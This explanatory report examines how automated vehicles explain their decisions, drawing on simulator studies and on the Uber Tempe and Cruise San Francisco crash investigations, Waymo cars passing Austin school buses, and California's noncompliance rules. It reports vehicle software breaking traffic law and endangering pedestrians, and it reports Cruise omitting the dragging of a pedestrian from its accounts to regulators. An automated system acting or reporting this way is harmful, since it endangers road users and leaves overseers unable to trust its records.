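In the main example, an automated car suddenly finds an obstacle in its lane. It can brake and hit the obstacle, steer into the posts at the roadside, or swerve into the opposite lane, where another car is approaching. Swerving is safe only if the oncoming car moves over. Suppose the oncoming car has a human driver who wants to keep her speed and stay away from the edge of her lane, which she believes is slippery.

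Schwammberger and colleagues define a conflict using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others do. Two parties are in conflict if each could reach all its goals by controlling the other, but no course of action reaches the goals of both. Information can remove or ease such a conflict. If the edge of the lane is actually dry and the oncoming driver learns this in time, she can move over without giving up any of her goals, and the conflict disappears. If the edge is slippery, she has to give up one of her goals, but she may do so willingly once she knows the alternative is a head-on crash.

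Before building such a system, engineers would imagine a perfect explanation that the other party receives and understands at once, and ask whether that party would then act as needed. An automated car certified to protect lives and help others would probably make room, but an uncertified one might keep going. If even a perfect explanation would not reduce the risk enough, the engineers have to find another safety measure. This is a sensible way to rule explanations out early, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that an explanation will work, because a driver two seconds from a collision won't absorb a message perfectly or instantly. Schwammberger and colleagues accept that engineers must later replace the assumption of a perfect explanation with realistic requirements.

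Their second example is more realistic. A cyclist is about to join the main road directly in front of an automated car, and they compare two messages, "Please do not merge as this car cannot stop in time" and "Don't merge!" They recommend the second because it is easier to take in. Although they propose using explanations for safety, they end up with an instruction that gives no reason when the listener has only seconds. It is at least a safer kind of instruction than "Walk", because a cyclist who wrongly obeys it usually loses a few seconds, while a pedestrian who wrongly obeys "Walk" may step in front of a car.

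Giving a reason may be more useful in Schwammberger and colleagues' third example, where an automated car waiting at a traffic light is blocking an emergency vehicle. Other cars are close in front and behind, so it can clear the way only if one of those drivers moves. A driver who sees a request to roll forward at a red light will probably want to know why before she complies, and she has time to read the answer. The researchers have not yet tested any of this on people and suggest a simulator study as the next step.

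### Passengers who hear about the car's mistakes

In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested spoken explanations on 39 passengers in a driving simulator at the University of Oxford. Each passenger wore a virtual reality headset and took three automated rides of about four minutes, during which a voice announced what the car had detected and why it was acting.

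On one ride, the explanations were vague. The voice called every pedestrian a "road user" and every traffic light a "traffic sign", without mentioning its colour, so a passenger could not tell if the software had misidentified something. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". On one of these rides, the voice made a single error in 22 explanations, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 explanations contained errors. For example, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist and described a green light as switched off. The car drove correctly on all three rides.

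After each ride, participants answered questions on seven-point scales:

| Explanations | Felt safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. They also felt significantly less safe on that ride than on the ride with one error, but not significantly less safe than on the vague ride. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors. Participants could also press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with many errors, 2.3 times on the vague ride and 1.6 times on the ride with one error.

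The faulty explanations gave passengers extra work. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure the car was making the right decision. Some participants found the vague explanations unintelligible, and one would have preferred to hear whether the light was red or green.

Omeiza and colleagues did not include a ride without explanations, so their results can't show whether any of these explanations was better than none. They also added the errors to the explanations afterwards, so passengers were anxious about mistakes that never affected the driving. In a real car, that anxiety could be justified, because software that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may also predict her next move wrongly.

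Passengers felt as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were almost always right, and vague ones never reveal an error. A company whose perception software often makes mistakes therefore has an incentive to keep its customers calmer by telling them less. But vague explanations would be useless to a crash investigator. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that explanations should suit the needs of different recipients, which is reasonable as long as the company also stores the specific version.

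### Passengers who ask questions

Perhaps a passenger would learn more by asking her own questions. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, first studied what people would ask. They showed 17 participants six 30-second videos filmed through the windscreen of a car supposedly driving itself. After each video, participants could type questions to the car. A researcher wrote the answers, using experts' notes on the scene.

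The participants asked more than 300 questions:

- 23.9% were about repairing trust after something had gone wrong, such as whether anyone was hurt.
- 23.3% were about what automated vehicles can do and how they work.
- 18.5% challenged a decision, such as moving forward with a car in front.
- 18.5% checked a theory about what had happened, such as whether rain had affected the brakes.
- 15.5% were about the car's surroundings or condition, such as the speed limit or whether its sensors were working.

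Participants seldom explicitly asked "why not" or "what if" questions. This slightly weakens the case for always stating what would have changed the car's action, although many of the challenges were implicitly questions about why the car had not done something else.

In the second study, Molaei and colleagues divided 83 new participants into four groups and showed them videos of only crashes and near-crashes. One group received no explanation. Another read a fixed text after each video, a third could ask a language model questions, and the last could do both. Everyone then took a quiz about the events in the videos.

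| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Questions only | 58.3 |
| Fixed text | 65.1 |
| Fixed text and questions | 65.1 |

The fixed text raised scores significantly. Being able to ask questions did not, either alone or in addition to the text. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The language model answered correctly 95% of the time when asked about the events, so it was not the main problem. But when participants could only ask questions, just 42% of their questions were about the events. People who have missed something in a scene may not know to ask about it.

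Quiz scores for the fixed text are probably inflated, because Molaei and colleagues based both the text and the correct answers on the same expert notes. People who read the text had therefore already seen some of the answers. The videos came from a study of human drivers, so the texts described what those drivers had done, rewritten as if a car were speaking. They could not faithfully explain any software's decisions. The study shows that a written account can help passengers understand an incident if they have time to read it.

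Watching only crashes and near-crashes may also have made participants too sceptical. All of them wrongly answered that automated vehicles cannot recognise a stopped vehicle ahead.

### What carries over to people outside

Passengers in these studies had nothing to decide, so they could listen to a whole sentence, and the car drove on even if the sentence confused them. Pedestrians in Ye's experiment had to choose a gap between vehicles four seconds apart, so long texts and follow-up questions are clearly unsuitable for them. Pedestrians also have not chosen to use the vehicle. A regular passenger can read about a company's explanations in its app and get used to them over many rides, whereas a pedestrian may meet vehicles from several companies on one street and cannot switch off any of their displays.

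The reaction to errors probably does carry over to pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting to cross and an approaching car shows "Stopping for cyclist", but there is no cyclist. The software may have detected her and misclassified her, as happened in the Oxford simulator, or it may not have detected her at all. She cannot tell which, so she would be wise to wait until the car has stopped. If the car had shown only "Stopping", she would not have had this doubt, but she also would not have been warned that the software might be making a mistake.

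Displaying a reason for braking might help pedestrians recognize messages meant for someone else. In Ye's experiment, a pedestrian who saw "Braking for cyclist" on a vehicle in the far lane would have known that the message was not about her. Researchers could test this by adding a third kind of text to the same virtual road and measuring whether fewer people step into the near lane. The longer text might cancel out the benefit, particularly with displays in both lanes.

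The case for explaining an automated vehicle's decisions to people outside it is strongest when they have more than a few seconds, such as a driver stuck behind a robotaxi at a green light. A firefighter or police officer whose way is blocked by the taxi also needs to know why it has stopped, to decide whether to wait for it, direct it or have it towed. Tran and colleagues found only three studies of emergency crews or construction workers.

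## Crash investigations in Tempe and San Francisco

Crash investigators have weeks to work out why a vehicle acted as it did, and they can use records that a pedestrian never sees. The Molly problem, in which an empty vehicle hits a girl and there are no witnesses, is a thought experiment about what those records should contain. The Autonomous Driving Alliance and the Technical University of Munich devised it as a counterpoint to the trolley problem, which is about whom a vehicle should hit if it cannot avoid everyone. The Molly problem is about what should happen after the collision. Bryn Balcombe, who chaired the group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) that took it up, told Swissinfo that it was a way to make people think about how much explainability an AI system needs.

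ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021) works through the scenario in detail. Its discussion raises five main questions:

1. Did the vehicle detect Molly, and how had its developer decided that it should drive near pedestrians?
2. How and why did the collision happen?
3. If the software was uncertain, could the vehicle have stopped and handed control to a remote operator?
4. Did the vehicle detect that it had hit someone?
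5. Did it then stop, call the police and record the scene?

The fifth question comes from a 1968 international convention on what human drivers must do after a crash. In a survey, the great majority of people thought that automated vehicles would do all three things, apparently unaware that there might be no rule requiring it. They also said they would pay for the necessary equipment, but they offered little compared with how strongly they preferred vehicles that had it. ITU suggests that regulation may therefore be needed.

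Two real crashes show how well investigators can answer such questions from vehicle records. Neither matches the scenario exactly, because a human operator was in the car in Tempe and there were bystanders in San Francisco.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was doing all the driving, but an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it, so this was not an automated vehicle in the sense defined earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline from the car's data:

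| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
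| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software detected Herzberg in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, although she was walking across the road towards the car's lane.

The predictions failed because they depended on how the software classified each object. The software combined an object's past positions with a goal typical for its class. For example, it assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, which in Herzberg's case would have shown that she was moving sideways.

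Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to keep classifying someone as a pedestrian for long enough to use their speed before it could predict that they would cross. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

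### Why the car did not brake in time

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³.

In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

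The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision, and by then it was too late for that. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the delay would not have been enough to stop the car, because its braking could build up at no more than 5 m/s³. The car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2. The Volvo that Uber had modified also had its own emergency braking system. This switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other.

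The operator was the main safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. That finding explains why nobody prevented the crash. It is compatible with the timeline of the software's errors, which explains why the software kept driving towards Herzberg.

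### What the Tempe records left out

Investigators could answer the first half of the first Molly question from the car's data, which showed when the software detected Herzberg, how it classified her, and what path it predicted at each moment. To understand why the predictions kept starting again, and why the car waited a second before responding to an emergency, they also needed to know how Uber had designed the software. An Uber executive and a Volvo director were members of the NTSB's vehicle automation group, and Uber supplied both the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded.

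The car had begun to slow down for a right turn at the next junction, and its speed fell from about 45 mph to 39 mph in the last 2.7 seconds. An outsider who saw only the speed data could easily think it was braking for Herzberg. The software did plan to slow down for her at the very end, but because of a communication delay, it is unclear whether that plan took effect before the operator grabbed the wheel.

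A written explanation produced during the drive could have been just as misleading. Two and a half seconds before impact, it might have read "Continuing because a bicycle is travelling along the next lane." This would have faithfully explained the software's decision at that moment without revealing that the software had just discarded the evidence that she was crossing.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The company reported that this version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started to brake more than 4 seconds before it. This test resembles the reruns described earlier, but the new version differed from the old one in several ways, including keeping an object's past positions after a reclassification and removing the one-second delay. The test therefore suggests that the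 changes together would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. Changing one part of the old software at a time would have been more informative, but would still have required Uber's help.

Even a good official explanation of a crash may not help people who sue. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars parties from using its accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. A bereaved family would have to obtain the data and hire its own experts to interpret them.

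### A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the lane of an empty robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Within a tenth of a second, it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The driver of the Nissan fled.

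Cruise (2024) later submitted two reports it had commissioned on the crash to the California Public Utilities Commission. The engineering firm Exponent examined what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials.

Exponent traced the second movement to two things the software got wrong. The first was the location of the impact. The software determined which side of the car had been hit from the position of the object it had been tracking just before the collision. By then it was tracking the woman only intermittently, and the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact.

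After a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After this supposed side impact, it was meant to stop in the outermost lane, clear of moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, so it should have stayed put. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, which was the second false fact. The software concluded that the car was not yet in an acceptable place to stop, so the car drove on.

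In the four-part form described earlier, the explanation would be:

1. The facts perceived: the car has had a side collision and is not in the outermost lane.
2. The rule applied: after a side collision of this severity, pull over to the outermost lane.
3. The exception or priority used: none.
4. What would have changed the action: if the software had registered a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop. With a correct map, it would also have stayed where it was.

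This explanation is faithful, and the rule follows from the facts as the software recorded them. Both of those facts were wrong.

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a car should wait for remote staff before it moves after a collision. Moving out of traffic after a minor collision is sensible, and cities had criticised Cruise for stranded cars that blocked roads. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. Cruise's staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. One of them later described seeing the woman thrown onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman's argument is convincing because waiting unnecessarily blocks a lane for a short time, while moving can kill someone trapped under the car.

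### Reading the Cruise data

The San Francisco data could also lead someone who did not know the software's design to blame the dragging on the wrong error. The error that mattered was about where the woman was. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, but Exponent found that losing the classification made no difference to what the car did after the collision, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it might be a person.

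The car came to rest after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Without that fault, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The stop could also be misread as a sign that the car had finally detected the pedestrian, but the software never classified or tracked her feet and lower legs after the impact, even though they were visible to one of its cameras throughout.

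Experts can disagree even when they have the same data. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the woman completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. The car commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before impact. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her. Koopman replies that the industry promises reactions faster than a human's, and that this car braked late for a computer.

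He also points out that before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane. It did so because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care as necessary when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, so Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. Exponent's list of causes does not include it.

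Cruise blacked out large parts of Exponent's report, including much of the detail on how the car tracked objects and responded to collisions. Outsiders can read the conclusions but cannot check every step of the analysis. Koopman therefore recommends assuming that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

### What Cruise told officials

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders spent the night trying to correct this with a short video that did not show the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted a message saying the car had moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day.

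According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash in those briefings and wait for questions. The video combined nine camera views, and the dragging was visible in one of them. What each audience received was different:

| Audience | What Cruise showed or wrote | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No |
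| US road-safety regulator (NHTSA), at a meeting | Full video, but it cut out or stopped early; Cruise sent the file that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full video, according to Quinn Emanuel; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | No |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Full video | Yes |
| Journalists | Video that ended at the collision | No |
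| NHTSA, in written reports after 1 and 10 days | Description of the crash up to the collision | No |

The omission at the NHTSA meeting is especially hard to excuse. Before the meeting, the agency had asked how the car was controlled after the impact, and whether its software or remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's preparation notes show that a company lawyer called the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue". The team prepared an answer in case officials asked about it, but nobody raised it. The form for the written reports also explicitly called for details of what happened after the crash.

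Cruise told journalists that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, and kept saying so after its leaders knew the car had dragged her. The car did reach zero speed, but for less than a tenth of a second, so the statement gave a false account of the crash even though it matched an entry in the record.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise deliberately misled regulators, although it reported second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and the belief that the video needed no explanation. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the officials who said they had been misled. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

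A complete record does not ensure disclosure if the company decides which part to show and what to say about it. Cruise's data showed the dragging from the start, and its engineers could explain it within hours. But an official watching nine small pictures over a bad connection was unlikely to notice it. Even Cruise's vice president of global government affairs said she first noticed that the car had moved again while showing the video to the mayor's adviser. Still, the record limited how long the omission could last. NHTSA learned of the dragging from the file Cruise sent, and the DMV said it heard about it from another agency.

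### Penalties and recommendations

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers in California, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. According to NHTSA, Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that by January 2024 the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff. Later that year, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation, an admission that undermines Quinn Emanuel's more generous conclusion.

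The recommendations after Tempe were mainly about preventing crashes. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. Submitting them was voluntary at the time. It asked Arizona to require an application for such tests, including a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It also wanted other states to adopt the same approach, and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system.

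Cruise filed its incomplete reports under a 2021 NHTSA order that required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. The order gave the agency a written account within a day, but the company wrote it. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted Cruise's first report, and two senior employees had to approve it. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or chief safety officer and a regulatory lawyer approve every report, and that Cruise correct its reports promptly as it learns more. This would help with honest mistakes, but less if the people who approve a report want to leave something out.

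None of the NTSB's six recommendations specifies what a vehicle must record. ITU (2020) used the Molly problem to argue before a UN working group on vehicle rules that recorders should collect more data. California's current rules on data recorders and European recording duties also address what recorders collect. The two crashes suggest that investigators would benefit most from having the software's design as well as its data, which they needed in Tempe, and from getting the data without having to rely on the company to point out what is in them, which regulators needed in San Francisco.

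## Robotaxis that break traffic rules in Austin and California

Federal agencies investigated the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco. When a robotaxi breaks a traffic rule and hits nobody, there may be no investigation unless somebody outside the company has evidence. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses provided that evidence.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus), because children may be crossing. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, staff at a company called Bus Patrol pick out likely offences in footage from the buses, the school district's police decide whether each one is a violation, and the vehicle's owner receives a citation by post. This procedure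 works for Waymo's cars because it doesn't need a driver and Waymo owns the cars.

On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. Their letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law.

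Four days later, Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA's defects office in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo whether it would suspend service around schools, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The violations continued after the fix:

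| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an evaluation after a Waymo car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo begins to install a software fix |
| 17 November 2025 | All affected cars have the fix |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's count stands at 19 |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall |
| 14 January 2026 | Austin's count stands at 24 |
| 25 March 2026 | A Waymo car passes another Austin school bus |
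| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

The count of 24 comes from School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is looking into the March incident.

Waymo's violations are a tiny part of the district's total. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that by the time Waymo's count was 19, the district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, which puts Waymo's share at roughly one in 350. Across the United States, drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week (2026). These figures can't show whether Waymo's cars behave worse than human drivers, because that depends on how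 often each meets a stopped bus. But when software causes a violation, every car with the same software may repeat it, so the reason for one violation is more useful to the public than one driver's excuse would be.

### Waymo's explanation and what it left out

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features to keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. An August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

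The fault therefore combined a doubtful prediction with rules that wrongly ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. The fix corrected that ranking. Nobody could have worked out the cause from the bus cameras' footage, which shows a car that slows or stops and then drives on, as an impatient driver would.

This explanation is specific enough for an engineer to act on, but it can't cover all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and did not limit them to Austin. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven are missing from Waymo's list. The new software also contained "other enhancements" to the cars' behaviour around school buses, but Waymo did not describe the problems these were meant to solve.

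The district also had trouble judging whether the fix worked. According to its letter, Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place, and five violations followed. The district's lawyers concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That was reasonable given what they knew, but the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have had the old software. The district had videos of the cars but no way to find out which version each was running.

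Violations after 17 November are harder to explain away. Austin's count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period that included the winter holidays. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA then opened its second inquiry, a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles, to assess the fix and find out what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete, but the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

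The fix may still have helped. The faulty update was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA had nearly a year of driving to examine afterwards, so a lower rate of violations could have produced a higher number. But either the fix was incomplete or something else also caused the cars to pass buses. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reports.

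### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later violations, on 12 January 2026, had a cause that the recall report does not mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students on a wide Austin street with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

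The software had correctly stopped the car, but a remote agent more than a thousand miles away gave it false information. If the software had produced a trace, it might have read "The car proceeded because the bus had no active signals." That would accurately describe the software's last step but omit the agent's part in the decision. Even "The car proceeded because remote staff answered no" would not explain why the agent was wrong. The video may have been unclear, or the agent may have misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

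An investigator can at least interview the agent, which she can't do with a neural network. She can also compare the agent's answer with video from the bus, which Waymo doesn't own. Without the bus cameras, the district would not have known about most of these violations or been able to dispute the reasons given for them.

Waymo's explanation came too late to save the district much work. By the time the company filed its recall report, the district had already gathered the videos, issued citations and written to the company. Waymo's monitoring had detected a car passing a bus on 22 September, more than two months before the report, but the company only later linked that event to the fault.

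### Notices of noncompliance in California

Since 1 July 2026, California has had a formal procedure for police officers who see a driverless car break the law, under Assembly Bill 1777, which the state passed in 2024. The state's DMV runs the procedure under the Article 3.7 rules for testing and the Article 3.8 rules for deployment, which means driving on public roads outside a testing programme.

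A traffic ticket normally goes to a driver. California's *Vehicle Code section 38752* lets an officer who observes an alleged violation by an automated vehicle issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours.

Article 3.8, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out the procedure. If an officer sees a robotaxi run a red light and pulls it over, she states her name and department, even if the car is empty, and leaves the notice where the company keeps the registration and insurance documents. If the driving looked dangerous, she can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the manufacturer's deadline to 24 hours. If she doesn't stop the car, she has 72 hours to send copies of the notice to the DMV and the company.

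The notice has to include the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the automated system was on. It has no space for the reason the car acted as it did. The company has to send the DMV "the notice and/or information related to the incident", but it has no duty to explain the incident at this stage. It can apparently meet the deadline by forwarding the officer's form.

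The company may contest "the nature or occurrence" of the violation. It could contest the occurrence by showing that the light was still amber, or the nature by showing that another officer had waved the car through. Either argument would normally need data from the car. A notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe. Neither the statute nor Article 3.8 sets a fine for a notice or a procedure for contesting one, so the main effect of a notice is to give the DMV a reason to look more closely.

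Austin's police issue citations after watching videos of violations. It is unclear whether an officer could issue a notice the same way, because the statute requires the officer to observe the violation and doesn't specify whether watching a recording counts.

### When the company has to give a cause

The DMV can ask for an explanation after a notice, or without one. Article 3.8 gives it several ways to do so:

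| Procedure | What can trigger it | What the DMV can obtain | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplemental information | A notice of noncompliance | Sensor data, video, and the software's steering and braking commands | None stated |
| Preliminary Information Notice | Any incident, including one reported by the public | A description with any factors that led to or caused the incident | "Reasonable time", or sooner if there may be an imminent hazard |
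| Request for Information | A violation or another safety issue | A full description with all such factors | "Reasonable time" |

California's rules first come close to requiring a faithful explanation in the Preliminary Information Notice, which Article 3.8 elsewhere calls a Preliminary Information Request. The DMV can use it to ask for the causes of a violation as well as the data, and a credible report from the public or a video posted online is sufficient grounds. Running a red light is one example of a violation that may justify a shorter deadline.

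The DMV can also ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and the software version involved. In Austin, this information would have settled much of the argument between Waymo and the district. A list of similar incidents would have shown how many violations came from the defect that the recall addressed, and the version numbers would have shown whether the five cars in November already had the fix.

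California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its rule changes presents Requests for Information as a way for the department to learn more about what happens on the road. The department also stopped collecting reports of every time a test car left automated mode, because they gave it no meaningful insight into safety. Asking about particular incidents should be more useful, as long as the DMV hears about them. The quarterly reports required by Article 3.8 cover miles driven, immobilised vehicles and system failures, but not traffic violations, so a company that discovers a violation through its own monitoring, as Waymo did in September 2025, can wait for the DMV to ask.

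Even then, the company's answer may explain little, because Article 3.8 does not define a contributing factor. The company might be able to write "A software issue affected the vehicle's response to the bus" without identifying the rule priority or the prediction that made the car move. The answer goes to the DMV, and Article 3.8 does not give the officer who wrote the notice or a parent who filmed the car a right to see it.

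The DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict a company's permit for submitting misleading information, and can do so immediately if the company misrepresents the safety of its vehicles. The DMV can also demand "all contributing factors", which makes it easier to prove an omission like Cruise's, when the company let officials overlook the dragging in its video.

### Breaking a rule for safety

A company has to certify that its software is designed to obey California's Vehicle Code and local traffic rules to obtain a deployment permit. Section 228.08(a)(12) of Article 3.8 makes an exception for departures from those rules that are "necessary to enhance the safety" of the vehicle's occupants or other road users.

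Unlike the British exceptions to the solid-line rule, California's exception applies to every traffic rule and doesn't specify the conditions. The word "necessary" suggests that the car must have no lawful alternative, while "enhance" could cover a slight improvement. The exception also doesn't settle whether a car may break a rule to make its passengers safer if doing so makes a pedestrian less safe.

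A robotaxi in California might stop for a school bus while a lorry approaches from behind too fast to stop. If the robotaxi pulls forward past the stop arm to avoid being crushed, the manoeuvre could look exactly like one of the Austin violations on the bus's video. To rely on the exception, the company would have to show that the software detected the lorry, that it moved because of the lorry, and that moving was safer for everyone nearby, including any child about to cross. An officer could check the claim about detection against another camera, but only the company's data and software could establish why the robotaxi moved.

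The exception is part of a certificate about how the company designed the car. It doesn't make the manoeuvre lawful under the Vehicle Code, so an officer could still issue a notice and the company would have to argue its case. But Article 3.8 doesn't require the software to log that it used the exception, or the company to report it, so the company could invent a justification afterwards. For example, Waymo could have defended its cars' behaviour as getting out of the way of a priority vehicle, which sounds like a safety measure, but it filed a recall instead.

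### No crash, no duty to record

A company can explain a violation properly only if it still has the data. Section 228.08(a)(9) requires a recorder that captures sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision with a vehicle, person or object. The company must keep the data for three years after the collision, in a form that nobody can alter.

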